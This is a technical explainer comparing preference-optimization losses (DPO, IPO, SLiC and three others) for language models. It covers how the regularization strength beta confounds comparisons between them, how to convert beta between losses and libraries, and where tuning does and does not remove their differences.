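# Does the choice of preference loss (DPO, IPO, SLiC and others) matter once the regularization strength is tuned?

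## The losses, the margin and the role of beta

Offline preference optimization methods adjust a language model to judgements of quality. They train on preference pairs, each made up of a prompt and two answers, one of which a person or another model marked as better. Researchers write y_w for the preferred answer and y_l for the rejected one, after "win" and "loss". The methods are called offline because the pairs exist before training begins, so nobody has to judge new answers from the model during training. The best-known are Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), Identity Preference Optimization (IPO) and Sequence Likelihood Calibration (SLiC).

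Training starts from a model that already answers reasonably well, usually one fine-tuned on example answers. A frozen copy of this model serves as the reference model, and the trained model should improve on it without drifting far from it. The offline methods inherited this aim from an older procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF first fits a reward model, a network that scores answers, to the preference pairs. It then trains the language model by reinforcement learning, commonly with proximal policy optimization (PPO), to produce high-scoring answers.

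The distance from the reference model enters RLHF as a penalty on the KL divergence. For a trained model π and a reference model π_ref, this is

KL(π, π_ref) = the average of log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) over answers y drawn from π.

The KL divergence of the trained model from the reference is zero when both models give every answer the same probability. A value of 3 means that the trained model gives its own answers, on a geometric average, about 20 times the probability that the reference gives them (e³ ≈ 20).

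Training against a reward model needs this penalty because the reward model's scores are estimates. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) explains that the penalty keeps the language model near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and preserves variety in the answers. If the penalty is too weak, training leads to over-optimization, in which quality first improves and then declines as KL divergence grows, even though the training objective keeps improving. Quality here is rated by a gold judge, the model or person that stands for true quality in an experiment. Gao, Schulman and Hilton had studied this effect in online RLHF, and *Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) found the same rise and fall with offline losses. Any method therefore needs a way to stop the model at a sensible distance, and comparisons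 between methods depend heavily on where each one stopped.

### From a reward to a loss on the model

RLHF states the trade-off between reward and distance as one quantity to maximize, where r(y) is the reward of answer y:

average reward of the model's answers − β · KL(π, π_ref).

The number β (beta) is the regularization strength. The problem has an exact solution:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp( r(y) / β ) / Z.

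Here Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. It depends on the prompt but not on the answer. With this π*, the quantity to maximize equals −β · KL(π, π*) + β · log Z. Since a KL divergence is never negative, the best choice is π = π*.

The formula multiplies the reference probability of each answer by a factor that grows with its reward, and beta sets how steeply. If the reference model gives two answers equal probability and their rewards are 1 and 0, the optimal model gives the better answer a probability of 0.52 at beta = 10, barely above the reference model's 0.5. That probability rises to 0.73 at beta = 1 and exceeds 0.9999 at beta = 0.1.

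DPO rests on reading this formula backwards. If the optimal model is a function of the reward, then the reward is a function of the optimal model. Taking logarithms gives r(y) = β · log( π*(y) / π_ref(y) ) + β · log Z. Subtracting the reward of the rejected answer from that of the preferred one cancels the awkward term with Z, which nobody can compute for a real language model, and leaves

r(y_w) − r(y_l) = β · ρ, where ρ = log( π(y_w) / π_ref(y_w) ) − log( π(y_l) / π_ref(y_l) ).

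The margin, ρ (rho), is the change in the preferred answer's log-probability from the reference model to the trained model, minus the same change for the rejected answer. Suppose training moves the preferred answer's log-probability from −40 to −37 and the rejected one's from −38 to −39. The changes are +3 and −1, so the margin is 4. It would also be 4 if the preferred answer had fallen by 1 and the rejected one by 5. At the start of training the two models are identical, so every margin is zero.

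To turn this into a loss, Rafailov and colleagues started with the standard method for fitting a reward model, which uses the Bradley-Terry model. That model sets the probability that people prefer one answer to another at σ(difference in rewards), where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The reward model's loss on a pair is the negative logarithm of that probability. Replacing the reward difference with β · ρ gives the DPO loss, −log σ(β · ρ). This loss needs no separate reward model and can be minimized by ordinary gradient descent on the language model. It has no KL term, and the reference model affects it only through the margin.

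Tang and colleagues observed that nothing in the substitution depends on the logistic function. Fitting a reward model amounts to binary classification, in which the task is to predict which of two answers people prefer, and statisticians have long had a stock of loss functions for that. Any of them, applied to β · ρ, yields a loss on the language model. The general form is

the average of f( β · ρ ) over the preference pairs,

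and a margin loss, in this sense, depends on a pair only through its margin. Tang and colleagues also proved that the equivalence behind DPO carries over. For any such f, the model that minimizes the offline loss is the model that RLHF would find with a reward that minimizes the same f. The result concerns the exact minimum over all possible models. Real training runs for a limited number of steps on a limited set of pairs and need not get there, and Tang and colleagues warn that lowering the offline loss does not always control KL divergence in the way that the equivalence suggests.

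### Six functions and what they do to a large margin

Tang and colleagues list six functions, three of which correspond to earlier methods. The slopes in the table follow from the formulas. Training raises a pair's margin where the slope is negative and lowers it where the slope is positive.

| Function | f(βρ) | Existing method | Slope at βρ = 0 | Slope at βρ = 4 | Effect on a pair with a large margin |
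|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | log(1 + exp(−βρ)) | DPO | −0.5 | −0.018 | keeps pushing, ever more weakly |
| Squared | (βρ − 1)² | IPO | −2 | +6 | pushes back |
| Hinge | max(0, 1 − βρ) | SLiC | −1 | 0 | stops |
| Exponential | exp(−βρ) | none | −1 | −0.018 | keeps pushing, ever more weakly |
| Truncated quadratic | (max(0, 1 − βρ))² | none | −2 | 0 | stops |
| Savage | 1 / (1 + exp(βρ))² | none | −0.25 | −0.0006 | keeps pushing, ever more weakly |

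All six functions slope downwards at zero, so the first training step away from the reference model moves every pair in the right direction. They differ once the model has learned a pair well. The logistic, exponential and Savage functions keep decreasing however large the margin gets, although the gain soon becomes tiny. The hinge and the truncated quadratic are flat from βρ = 1 onwards, so a pair beyond that point contributes nothing more to training, though its margin can still drift because all pairs share the same model weights. The squared function has its minimum at βρ = 1 and penalizes overshooting as severely as falling short, so it brings back a pair that has gone too far.

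A preference loss appears to need a push that weakens as the model learns a pair. Rafailov and colleagues tried a baseline called unlikelihood training, which raises the log-probability of preferred answers and lowers that of rejected ones with constant force. When both parts have equal weight, f in the notation above is a straight line. On a summarization task, the resulting model produced long strings of the word "when". DPO avoids this because its gradient is scaled by σ(−β · ρ), which shrinks as the model learns to order a pair correctly.

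Tang and colleagues describe their family as one of convex functions, but the Savage loss is not convex. It stays between 0 and 1 for every margin, which a convex function can do only if it is constant. Its second derivative is negative wherever βρ is below −ln 2 ≈ −0.69. In that region, the loss pushes less on a pair the more badly the model gets it wrong, whereas the logistic loss pushes hardest on the worst pairs. People who use the Savage loss in ordinary classification value this property, since a wildly wrong prediction may reflect a bad label. Because Savage is not convex, results about the family that rely on convexity may not hold for it.

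The row for SLiC needs a caution as well. The method that Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, applied to human preferences has the loss

max( 0, δ − log π(y_w) + log π(y_l) ) − λ · log π(y_target).

The first part of the SLiC loss is a hinge on the raw log-probabilities, without dividing by the reference model. It stops pushing the preferred and rejected responses apart once the gap between their log-probabilities reaches δ. The second part is a supervised term with weight λ, which rewards the model for keeping a given target answer likely. Zhao and colleagues use it to hold the model near its starting point, as the KL penalty does in RLHF. Tang and colleagues say they omit this term. Later comparisons often use "SLiC" to mean only the hinge on β · ρ, and results for that loss are weak evidence about the 2023 method, which restrains the model through a separate term.

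### Why beta confounds the comparison

The function f and the value of beta both limit how far a model moves. With the hinge, the slope becomes zero once the margin ρ reaches 1/beta, which is 10 at beta = 0.1 and 2 at beta = 0.5. The logistic function's slope never reaches zero, but beta controls how quickly it shrinks as the margin grows. At beta = 0.1, a pair with a margin of 10 still has 54 percent of its starting slope. At beta = 1, the same pair has about a ten-thousandth of its starting slope and has almost no further effect on training.

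Suppose someone trains one model with DPO and another with the hinge loss, both at beta = 0.1, on a task where quality peaks at margins around 5. Both models will overshoot if training lasts long enough. DPO will probably overshoot further, because the hinge loss stops pushing margins up once they reach 10 and DPO does not, so the hinge loss will look better. A larger beta for DPO might remove the gap entirely. In that case, the gap would have come from how far each model moved from the reference model, and the experiment would be wrongly read as showing that the hinge loss is better.

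Part of the difference between two functions is therefore only a difference of scale, and beta can absorb it. The remainder is the loss shape, meaning the curvature of f and its behaviour at large margins. The choice among DPO, IPO and SLiC matters to the extent that loss shape affects quality after each loss has its own best beta. (The original papers do not even use the regularization parameter in the same way, so equal numbers in two papers need not mean equal restraint.)

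### What the 2023 papers claimed

The papers that introduced these methods for preference data had a different target. Two of them set out to replace reinforcement learning.

Rafailov and colleagues claimed that DPO matches or beats PPO while being far simpler to run. In their most careful test, GPT-2-large, a small language model, continued film reviews, and a sentiment classifier both supplied the preferences and measured the true reward. They trained DPO at four values of beta (0.05, 0.1, 1 and 5) and PPO at four target levels of KL divergence, as part of a sweep of 22 runs, and found that DPO obtained more reward than PPO at every level of KL. On summaries of Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset, they used a single beta of 0.5. GPT-4, as judge, preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones about 61 percent of the time, against 57 percent for PPO at its best sampling temperature. They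 note that they did not meaningfully tune beta on this task, so DPO might have done better still. For dialogue they kept their default beta of 0.1 and had no working PPO model for comparison, since the public one they tried did not beat the untuned base model. They therefore varied beta only in the sentiment test, where they compared DPO with PPO and simpler baselines such as unlikelihood training.

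Zhao and colleagues made a similar case for SLiC-HF on the same Reddit data. They had human raters compare summaries from their own 770-million-parameter model with the published summaries of an earlier 6-billion-parameter RLHF model, rather than training PPO themselves. Raters preferred SLiC-HF by 66 to 34 percent when an 11-billion-parameter ranking model had sorted the training pairs, and by 56 to 44 percent when a reward model had sorted them. The paper does not mark the second result as statistically significant. The SLiC-HF summaries were also longer (about 37 words against 33 in the first comparison), and at matched length the two systems were about even. The claim that SLiC-HF is competitive with PPO and easier to run is fair on this evidence. However, the paper reports only one value for the margin δ (1.0) and none for the regularization weight λ, so it does not show how sensitive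 the result is to regularization strength.

Of the three papers, only *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024; first posted October 2023), which introduced IPO, criticized another margin loss. Azar and colleagues argued that DPO can ignore the reference model altogether when the data always favour one answer over another. The logistic loss then has no minimum at any finite margin, whatever the regularization strength, whereas the squared loss has its minimum at a finite margin that the user controls. This argument is relevant here because it concerns the shape of the loss. Azar and colleagues supported it with toy problems of two to four possible answers, which they ran at several strengths, and left language models to future work. None of the three papers trained a language model with more than one of DPO, IPO and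 SLiC, let alone at the best beta for each.

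## Converting beta from one loss to another

DPO and IPO runs compared "at β = 0.1" usually have different regularization strengths. Authors and software libraries use β for different quantities, and even when the formulas agree, the same β regularizes more strongly under some losses than others. Comparing losses therefore requires writing each one in the common form f(βρ) and then correcting for the curvature of f.

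### Which beta a formula contains

The squared loss causes the most confusion. Tang and colleagues write it as (βρ − 1)², which has its minimum at a margin of 1/β. The original IPO paper writes it as (ρ − 1/(2τ))², where τ (tau) is the regularization strength, and this form has its minimum at 1/(2τ). The two losses agree on the best margin when

β = 2τ.

Many later authors and programmers kept the IPO paper's formula but renamed τ as beta. *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* gives IPO's target margin as 1/(2β). TRL, a widely used training library from Hugging Face, follows the same convention, and its current documentation page, *DPO Trainer*, equates the beta setting for IPO with the IPO paper's τ. Setting beta to 0.1 for IPO in TRL therefore gives a target of 5, whereas Tang and colleagues' formula gives 10.

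Hugging Face's older *DPO Trainer* page, for version 0.9.4, described IPO's beta as the reciprocal of the gap between the two answers. That is correct for Tang and colleagues' beta but off by a factor of two for τ. The code is a safer guide than the documentation. If the target in the code is 1/(2 · beta), then beta is τ.

DPO is simpler because Rafailov and colleagues, Tang and colleagues and Hugging Face all put beta inside the logistic function. However, on its current page Hugging Face describes beta as controlling "the strength of the preference signal" and also states that a higher beta means less deviation from the reference model. A reader who saw only the first description might raise beta to give the preferences more weight, and would get a model that stays closer to the reference.

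The hinge loss is written either as max(0, 1 − βρ), whose gradient is zero once the margin ρ exceeds 1/β, or as max(0, δ − ρ), whose gradient is zero once ρ exceeds δ. Factoring δ out of the second version gives δ · max(0, 1 − ρ/δ), so β = 1/δ. TRL uses the first version, so Hugging Face describes beta as the reciprocal of the margin. In torchtune, PyTorch's fine-tuning library, the same parameter is named gamma, defaults to 0.1 and is labeled an "equivalent temperature parameter (from DPO)". That label is only loosely true, because DPO's logistic loss has no margin beyond which its gradient is zero.

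No such conversion exists for the SLiC-HF loss of 2023, whose hinge compares raw log-probabilities. Suppose the reference model gives the preferred answer a log-probability of −40 and the rejected one −38. The raw gap starts at −2, so with δ = 1 the loss reaches zero only when ρ reaches 3. If the two starting values were swapped, the gap would start at +2 and the loss would be zero from the start. The value of ρ at which the loss reaches zero therefore varies from pair to pair, and no single beta can reproduce that.

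### Matching the losses near the reference model

With every loss in the form f(βρ), equal betas still do not give equal restraint. Tang and colleagues offer a rule for small margins, which is where every training run begins. Near ρ = 0, a parabola approximates any smooth f:

f(βρ) ≈ f(0) + f′(0) · βρ + ½ · f″(0) · β²ρ².

The term with the slope f′(0), which is negative, rewards a larger margin. The term with the curvature f″(0) penalizes distance from zero in either direction and so acts as the regularizer. The parabola has its minimum at ρ = |f′(0)| / (β · f″(0)). A squared loss with strength β′ has its minimum at 1/β′, so the two coincide when

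β′ = β · f″(0) / |f′(0)|.

So near the reference model, every smooth loss in the family behaves like IPO with an adjusted beta. The ratio f″(0)/|f′(0)| gives the adjustment, and the table applies it to the six functions. The table's last two columns use τ for the IPO setting, as most code does.

| Function | Slope f′(0) | Curvature f″(0) | Ratio | Beta that matches IPO at τ = 0.1 | IPO's τ that matches this loss at beta = 0.1 |
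|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (DPO) | −1/2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 0.4 | 0.025 |
| Squared (IPO) | −2 | 2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| Exponential | −1 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| Truncated quadratic | −2 | 2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| Savage | −1/4 | 1/8 | 1/2 | 0.4 | 0.025 |
| Hinge (SLiC) | −1 | 0 | 0 | none | none |

People most often need to convert between DPO and IPO. IPO at τ = 0.1 has a target margin of 1/(2 × 0.1) = 5. In Tang and colleagues' form, this is the squared loss at beta = 0.2, and because the logistic ratio is one half, the matching DPO beta is twice that, 0.4. In the other direction, DPO at its usual beta of 0.1 corresponds to a squared loss at 0.05, or τ = 0.025, with a target margin of 20. DPO's beta should therefore be about four times IPO's τ, with one factor of two coming from the notation and another from the curvature.

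The rule is accurate up to about half the target margin and gets steadily worse after that, which is why it fails for strong preferences. For IPO at τ = 0.1 and DPO at beta = 0.4, the push on a pair at a margin of 1 is 80 percent of its value at zero margin under both losses. At a margin of 2.5, it is 50 percent for IPO and 54 percent for DPO. At IPO's target margin of 5, its push is zero, but DPO's is still 24 percent and continues beyond that margin.

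The hinge is linear around zero, so it has no curvature there and the formula gives β′ = 0. That would mean no regularization, which is wrong because the hinge stops pushing once the margin reaches 1/β. A rough substitute is to match the margins at which the two losses stop pushing. With β = 0.2, the hinge stops at a margin of 5, which is where IPO with τ = 0.1 has its minimum. However, the hinge pushes at full strength up to that point, while IPO's push weakens as it approaches, so the hinge model will probably have moved further after the same number of steps.

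These conversions are best used to centre each loss's search range. They cannot replace the search, and the evidence for them is mixed. In Tang and colleagues' own sweep, the squared loss peaked at a smaller beta than the logistic loss, as predicted, but it also peaked at a smaller beta than the exponential loss. The squared and exponential losses have the same ratio, so they should have peaked at about the same beta.

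### Learning rate, training length and gradient size

Beta is only one of the settings that determine how far a model moves from the reference model. Training starts there, so a run that ends early stays close to it whatever the loss. Tang and colleagues found that, for DPO, the points from runs at neighbouring betas join up when plotted by KL divergence and win rate. They concluded that a fixed beta can probably reach a chosen KL divergence if training runs for the right number of steps. Within limits, a shorter run can substitute for a larger beta.

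With Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, each step changes each weight by an amount roughly proportional to the learning rate, so a higher rate also takes the model further in the same number of steps. When beta is small, the learning rate matters more than beta does. The term βρ then stays close to zero for most of the run, where every loss is close to a straight line and the regularizing curvature has hardly any effect, so the learning rate and number of steps determine where the run ends.

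TRL's default learning rate was 5 × 10⁻⁵ in version 0.9.4 and is 10⁻⁶ in the current version, fifty times smaller. The default beta has stayed at 0.1 and the default training length at three passes through the data. Two people who ran "DPO with default settings" on these two versions may therefore have produced models at very different distances from the reference model. A report of a tuned comparison needs to give the learning rate and number of steps along with beta.

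The two ways of writing the squared loss also differ in the size of their gradients. Tang and colleagues' form equals β² times the other:

(βρ − 1)² = β² · (ρ − 1/β)².

The factor doesn't move the minimum, but it changes the size of the gradient. At τ = 0.1, the slope with respect to ρ at the start of training is −10 in the IPO paper's form and −0.4 in Tang and colleagues', a ratio of 25. At τ = 0.01, the slopes are −100 and −0.04, a ratio of 2,500. Under plain gradient descent with the same learning rate, the two forms would therefore train at very different speeds.

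Adam removes most of this difference, because it divides each update by a running estimate of the gradient's size, which cancels a constant factor. The cancellation is incomplete when the trainer clips gradients, scaling down any above a set size (1 by default in TRL). A loss with large gradients may exceed that limit at nearly every step, so all batches count about equally, while the same loss in its smaller form preserves the differences between batches. The factor also matters when the trainer adds a second loss, such as SLiC's supervised term, because it then sets the balance between the two, and changing beta changes that balance.

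TRL also has an option that changes what beta restrains. *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* introduces the method behind it, TR-DPO, which updates the reference model during training. With this option on, TRL by default replaces the reference every 512 steps with a mixture of 60 percent of the current model and 40 percent of the old reference. The margin then measures movement away from a model that has itself moved, so the same beta permits more total drift from the starting point. The option is off by default. Results obtained with it should not be plotted on the same beta axis as results obtained without it.

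### Summed or averaged log-probabilities

The largest hidden change in regularization comes from how a program computes log π(y). A language model assigns a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word), and the log-probability of the whole answer is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. The derivation of DPO and the definition of the margin both use this sum, but some programs divide it by the number of tokens.

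Grinsztajn and colleagues (2024), in *Averaging log-likelihoods in direct alignment*, explain why one might average log-probabilities over tokens instead of summing them. A summed log-probability depends on the length of the answer. The loss in supervised training does not, because programs usually average it over tokens. Averaging in the preference loss would make the two kinds of training consistent.

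Averaging log-probabilities over tokens instead of summing them reduces the effective beta by a factor of the answer length. If both answers have L tokens, the averaged margin is ρ/L, and f(β · ρ/L) is the original loss with beta divided by L. For answers of 100 tokens, IPO at τ = 0.1 with averaging is therefore equivalent to IPO at τ = 0.001 with summing. Its target is a difference of 5 per token, or 500 over the whole answer, which may be out of reach. If the reference model gives the preferred answer an average log-probability of −1 per token, that answer can gain at most 1 per token, and the rejected answer would have to lose at least 4. Training would end long before that, and the gradient of the IPO loss with respect to the margin would stay almost constant throughout.

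When the two answers differ in length, averaging can even reverse the sign of the margin. Suppose that training raises the log-probability of a 200-token preferred answer by 4 and that of a 50-token rejected answer by 2. The summed margin is +2. Per token, the preferred answer has gained 0.02 and the rejected one 0.04, so the averaged margin is −0.02. The same pair therefore counts as partly learned under the summed loss but as going wrong under the averaged loss. No choice of beta makes the two losses equivalent when lengths vary, although multiplying by a typical length gives a usable first guess.

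This detail differed between DPO and IPO within a single library. On the page for version 0.9.4, Hugging Face stated that TRL averaged the log-probabilities for IPO, "unlike DPO which is summed only", and attributed the choice to the IPO paper. The paper gives this choice little support, because its derivation concerns the probability of whole answers and its toy experiments had no tokens to average over. At the shared default beta of 0.1, IPO is regularized about four times as strongly as DPO if its log-probabilities are summed, but about 25 times more weakly than DPO if they are averaged over 100 tokens.

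TRL's implementation of IPO also had an early fault. *RLHF and alternatives*, a series of articles from the data-annotation company Argilla, warned that an unspecified "discrepancy" meant readers had to use the library's development version to train with IPO. The cause may have been a mix-up between summing and averaging, since Hugging Face later documented special treatment for IPO, but the warning does not establish this. Whatever the cause, an early result in which IPO trained with TRL does much better or worse than DPO is weak evidence about the losses unless the report names the library version. The current documentation does not specify whether TRL sums or averages for IPO, although it lists a length-normalized version of the logistic loss as a separate option, so users have to check the code.

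Sweeping beta does not solve the problem if every loss gets the same grid. In *Comparing Preference Alignment Algorithms*, a set of training recipes, Hugging Face varied beta over ten values, 0.01 and then 0.1 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1, for DPO, IPO and KTO. With two combinations of model and dataset, that makes 60 runs, all at a fixed learning rate. This is far better than a comparison at one beta. However, if beta means τ for IPO and the program sums log-probabilities over tokens, the IPO grid corresponds to DPO betas from 0.04 to 3.6, so no IPO run matches DPO's runs at 0.01. If the program averages them over answers of about 200 tokens, the same grid corresponds to DPO betas from 0.0002 to 0.018, and the two searches barely overlap. IPO would then need τ from about 0.5 to 45 to cover DPO's range.

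A run's logs provide a partial check on all these conversions. TRL records the average difference between the scores of preferred and rejected answers as "rewards/margins", which for DPO is β · ρ. Dividing it by beta gives the average margin, which can be compared between DPO runs at different betas. For IPO, the figure must also be multiplied by the answer length if the log-probabilities are averages rather than sums. If two runs that should match under the conversion rule have average margins of 3 and 60, their settings are mismatched, and their win rates are not yet evidence for or against either loss.

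## What one tuned beta can and cannot make equal

Matching the losses' curvatures puts them on a common scale only while margins are small. A model that trains for long enough leaves that range and settles at its loss's minimum, which differs between losses. Comparing these minima shows which differences a well-chosen beta must remove and which it cannot.

### The best margin for a preference of a given strength

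People rarely agree unanimously about two answers. Suppose they prefer answer y₁ to answer y₂ with probability p, and the data contain many judgements of this pair. Let u stand for β · ρ, where ρ is the margin of y₁ over y₂. A fraction p of the judgements contributes f(u) to the loss. The rest, in which y₂ won, contribute f(−u). The average loss is therefore

p · f(u) + (1 − p) · f(−u),

and the best u for each function follows from setting the slope to zero.

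For the logistic function, the average loss has zero slope when e^u = p / (1 − p), so the best u is the log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), also written logit(p). The Savage function is (1 − s)² with s = σ(u), so its average loss is p(1 − s)² + (1 − p)s². This is lowest at s = p, so the best u is again logit(p). For the exponential function, the slope is zero when e^(2u) = p / (1 − p), so the best u is half the log-odds. The squared function has average loss p(u − 1)² + (1 − p)(u + 1)², which is lowest at u = 2p − 1. The truncated quadratic equals the squared function for u between −1 and 1, so it has the same minimum whenever p is below 1.

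With the hinge loss, by contrast, the best u is 1 for both a near-tie and a clear preference. Between −1 and 1, the average loss is the straight line 1 − (2p − 1)u, which falls all the way to u = 1 if p is even slightly above one half. Beyond that point, the loss rises again.

These are standard classification results. *On the Calibration of Multiclass Classification with Rejection* (2019) derives 2p − 1 for both the squared loss and its truncated version, and *A General Theory for Structured Prediction with Smooth Convex Surrogates* (2019) gives the hinge result.

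| Function | Best βρ | p = 0.6 | p = 0.75 | p = 0.9 | p = 0.99 | Value at 0.99 ÷ value at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (DPO), Savage | logit(p) | 0.41 | 1.10 | 2.20 | 4.60 | 11.3 |
| Exponential | ½ · logit(p) | 0.20 | 0.55 | 1.10 | 2.30 | 11.3 |
| Squared (IPO), truncated quadratic | 2p − 1 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 4.9 |
| Hinge (SLiC) | 1 if p > ½ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

All six functions favour the answer that most people prefer. Tang and colleagues make the same point and add that the size of the prediction can differ drastically between losses. The best margin is the tabulated value divided by beta, so tuning beta multiplies all of a loss's margins by the same factor and cannot change the last column.

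### Where tuning removes the difference

With a single prompt and two possible answers, there is only one margin, and beta can set it to any value. For example, if p = 0.75 and the desired margin is 2, the logistic loss reaches it at beta = 0.55, the exponential at 0.27, the squared at 0.25 and the hinge at 0.5. The margin and the reference model together determine the probabilities of both answers, so the four trained models give the same probabilities.

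For the logistic, Savage and exponential losses, the result extends to any number of prompts. Their rows in the table are proportional, so the exponential loss at beta = 0.05 has exactly the same optimal model as DPO at beta = 0.1. The curvature rule gives the same factor of two for small margins, but here it holds for margins of every size. *A Tunable Loss Function for Binary Classification* (2019) describes a family of losses whose best margin is α · logit(p), where α is adjustable. The logistic loss has α = 1 and the exponential loss has α = ½. Within that family, tuning beta has the same effect on the optimal model as choosing α.

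Prompts with three or more answers need one more condition, because the margin of y₁ over y₃ is the margin of y₁ over y₂ plus that of y₂ over y₃. Log-odds add in the same way if the preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model. For example, if people prefer y₁ to y₂ and y₂ to y₃ with probability 0.75 each, the log-odds are 1.10 for each pair. Bradley-Terry then implies log-odds of 1.10 + 1.10 = 2.20 for y₁ over y₃, which is a probability of 0.9, and the three log-odds losses can fit every pair at once. If preferences violate Bradley-Terry, for instance because people prefer y₁ to y₂, y₂ to y₃ and y₃ to y₁, none of these losses can fit every pair exactly, and their best fits may differ.

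Even when Bradley-Terry holds, minimizing the squared loss can require a compromise between targets. In the same example, the targets are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8, but the first two fitted values must add up to the third. If all three pairs appear equally often, the fitted values are about 0.43, 0.43 and 0.87. If comparisons of y₂ with y₃ are rare, they are near 0.5, 0.3 and 0.8. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) states more generally that the best IPO model depends on the sampling of answers as well as on the preferences and the reference model. Two IPO runs on the same human preferences can therefore have different optimal models if their datasets pair the answers differently.

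### Where a difference survives tuning

The simplest case that tuning cannot fix has two prompts, one with a weak preference and one with a strong preference. The figures below are original arithmetic on an idealized case and come from no published experiment. Assume that:

- the two prompts are equally common and have two answers each, with p = 0.6 for one prompt and p = 0.9 for the other;
- the reference model gives every answer probability ½;
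- the true reward gap between the two answers is logit(p), which is 0.41 for the weak preference and 2.20 for the strong one;
- each loss reaches its exact minimum, at whatever beta gives the chosen KL divergence, and that divergence is small.

For a small margin ρ, the better answer's probability is about ½ + ρ/4 and the KL divergence is about ρ²/8. The average gain in reward is therefore proportional to 0.41ρ₁ + 2.20ρ₂, and the KL divergence to ρ₁² + ρ₂². For a fixed KL divergence, the gain is largest when the margins are proportional to the reward gaps, a ratio of about 1 to 5.4. The logistic, Savage and exponential losses produce exactly that ratio. The squared loss produces 1 to 4 and the hinge loss 1 to 1.

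The share of the best possible gain that a loss obtains is the cosine of the angle between its pair of targets and the pair of reward gaps. For the squared loss this is

(0.2 × 0.405 + 0.8 × 2.197) / ( √(0.2² + 0.8²) × √(0.405² + 2.197²) ) = 1.839 / 1.842 ≈ 0.998.

Replacing both targets with 1 gives about 0.82 for the hinge, so at equal KL divergence it falls 18 percent short of the achievable reward, compared with 0.2 percent for the squared loss. This is because the hinge moves the model as far on the near-tie as on the clear preference, which adds KL divergence for little reward.

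These shares depend on the mix of preferences:

| Preference strengths | Logistic, Savage, exponential | Squared, truncated quadratic | Hinge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.9 | 100% | 99.8% | 82% |
| 0.6 and 0.99 | 100% | 99.4% | 77% |
| 0.9 and 0.99 | 100% | 97.2% | 94% |

The squared loss does worst when both preferences are strong, because 2p − 1 differs little between p = 0.9 and p = 0.99. The hinge does better there because treating the two prompts alike is less of a mistake. The small-KL assumption matters little for the 0.6 and 0.9 pair. At an average KL divergence of 0.19, which DPO reaches with beta = 1, exact calculation still gives 99.8 percent for the squared loss and 85 percent for the hinge.

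The assumption about the reward matters more, since it favours the logistic loss from the start. Zhang and Ranganath (2025) argue in *Preference learning made easy* that preference data alone justify only one kind of evaluation, a win rate, possibly after an increasing transformation of each preference probability. Average reward is the version that uses log-odds, provided that Bradley-Terry holds, while an ordinary win rate uses the probabilities directly. Under the ordinary win rate against the reference model, the gap between the two answers is proportional to 2p − 1. In the two-prompt example, the squared loss is then optimal, the logistic loss obtains 99.8 percent of the optimum, and the hinge obtains 86 percent. DPO and IPO therefore rank differently under average reward and win rate, but the difference between them is tiny under both.

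Azar and colleagues report a larger disagreement, using constructed preferences among four answers. Three of the answers form a cycle, each beating the next, and the fourth, y₄, beats each of them with probability 0.75. Within the cycle, y₁ beats y₂ with probability 0.99 but loses to y₃. At regularization strength 0.1, they found that the policy trained with IPO chose y₄ and the one trained with DPO chose y₁. They attributed DPO's result to the 0.99 preference for y₁ over y₂.

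If all pairs are equally common, that disagreement does not occur at the exact minima. At the minimum of the logistic loss, each answer's predicted average win rate equals its actual average win rate, so the answers rank by average win rate. The squared loss gives the same ranking. Against the other three answers, y₄ has an average win rate of 0.75 and y₁ has 0.50, so y₄ should rank first under both losses. The reported difference more likely came from the sample of pairs or from incomplete training than from a difference between the two losses.

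### Preferences without any disagreement

The table stops at p = 0.99 because the log-odds are infinite at p = 1. Azar and colleagues base their claim that DPO can ignore the reference model on the p = 1 case. Their main illustration has three answers and a dataset of three pairs, in which y₁ beats y₂, y₂ beats y₃ and y₁ beats y₃. The reference model is uniform, and the trained model consists of three adjustable numbers that a softmax turns into probabilities. They trained for 18,000 Adam steps with nine sampled pairs per step, and repeated every run with ten random seeds. DPO put all the probability on y₁ at every regularization strength they tried, while IPO stayed close to uniform when the regularization was strong.

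Tang and colleagues tested all six losses on the same problem at beta = 1. The logistic, exponential and Savage losses drove the model to y₁ alone, while the other three kept it closer to the reference.

At the minimum of the squared loss, the margin of y₁ over y₂ equals that of y₂ over y₃ by symmetry. If this margin is a, the margin of y₁ over y₃ is 2a, and the loss 2(a − 1)² + (2a − 1)² is lowest at a = 2/3. The probabilities are then proportional to e^(4/3), e^(2/3) and 1, which gives 0.56, 0.29 and 0.15. The hinge and truncated quadratic losses reach zero once neighbouring answers are a margin of 1 apart, so gradient descent from the uniform model stops there, at about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

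In this case no beta makes the logistic and squared losses equal at their minima, because the logistic loss has no minimum. The result is correct, but it describes a limit that language-model training doesn't approach. Over 18,000 steps of nine pairs each, each of the three distinct pairs came up about 54,000 times, whereas a typical language-model run passes through its data one to three times.

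In a run of limited length, a larger beta does restrain the logistic loss, because it slows the growth of the margin. Suppose we run plain gradient descent on one pair that people always judge the same way, and a gradient of a given size always moves the margin by the same amount. The number of steps needed to reach margin ρ is proportional to (e^(βρ) + βρ − 1) / β². Reaching a margin of 10 takes about 80 times as many steps at beta = 1 as at beta = 0.1. Adam weakens this effect because it scales small gradients up, which probably helped DPO reach the extreme in the experiment by Azar and colleagues.

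### Early stopping

Stopping early keeps the logistic loss from driving margins to infinity, and it also makes the losses behave more alike. At the start of training, the slope of the average loss with respect to the margin is β · f′(0) · (2p − 1). The choice of f affects this slope only through f′(0), which is the same for every pair. So if the same push moves every prompt's margin by the same amount, all six losses begin by moving margins in proportion to 2p − 1. In the two-prompt example, this is the squared loss's ratio of 1 to 4, which obtains 99.8 percent of the best reward.

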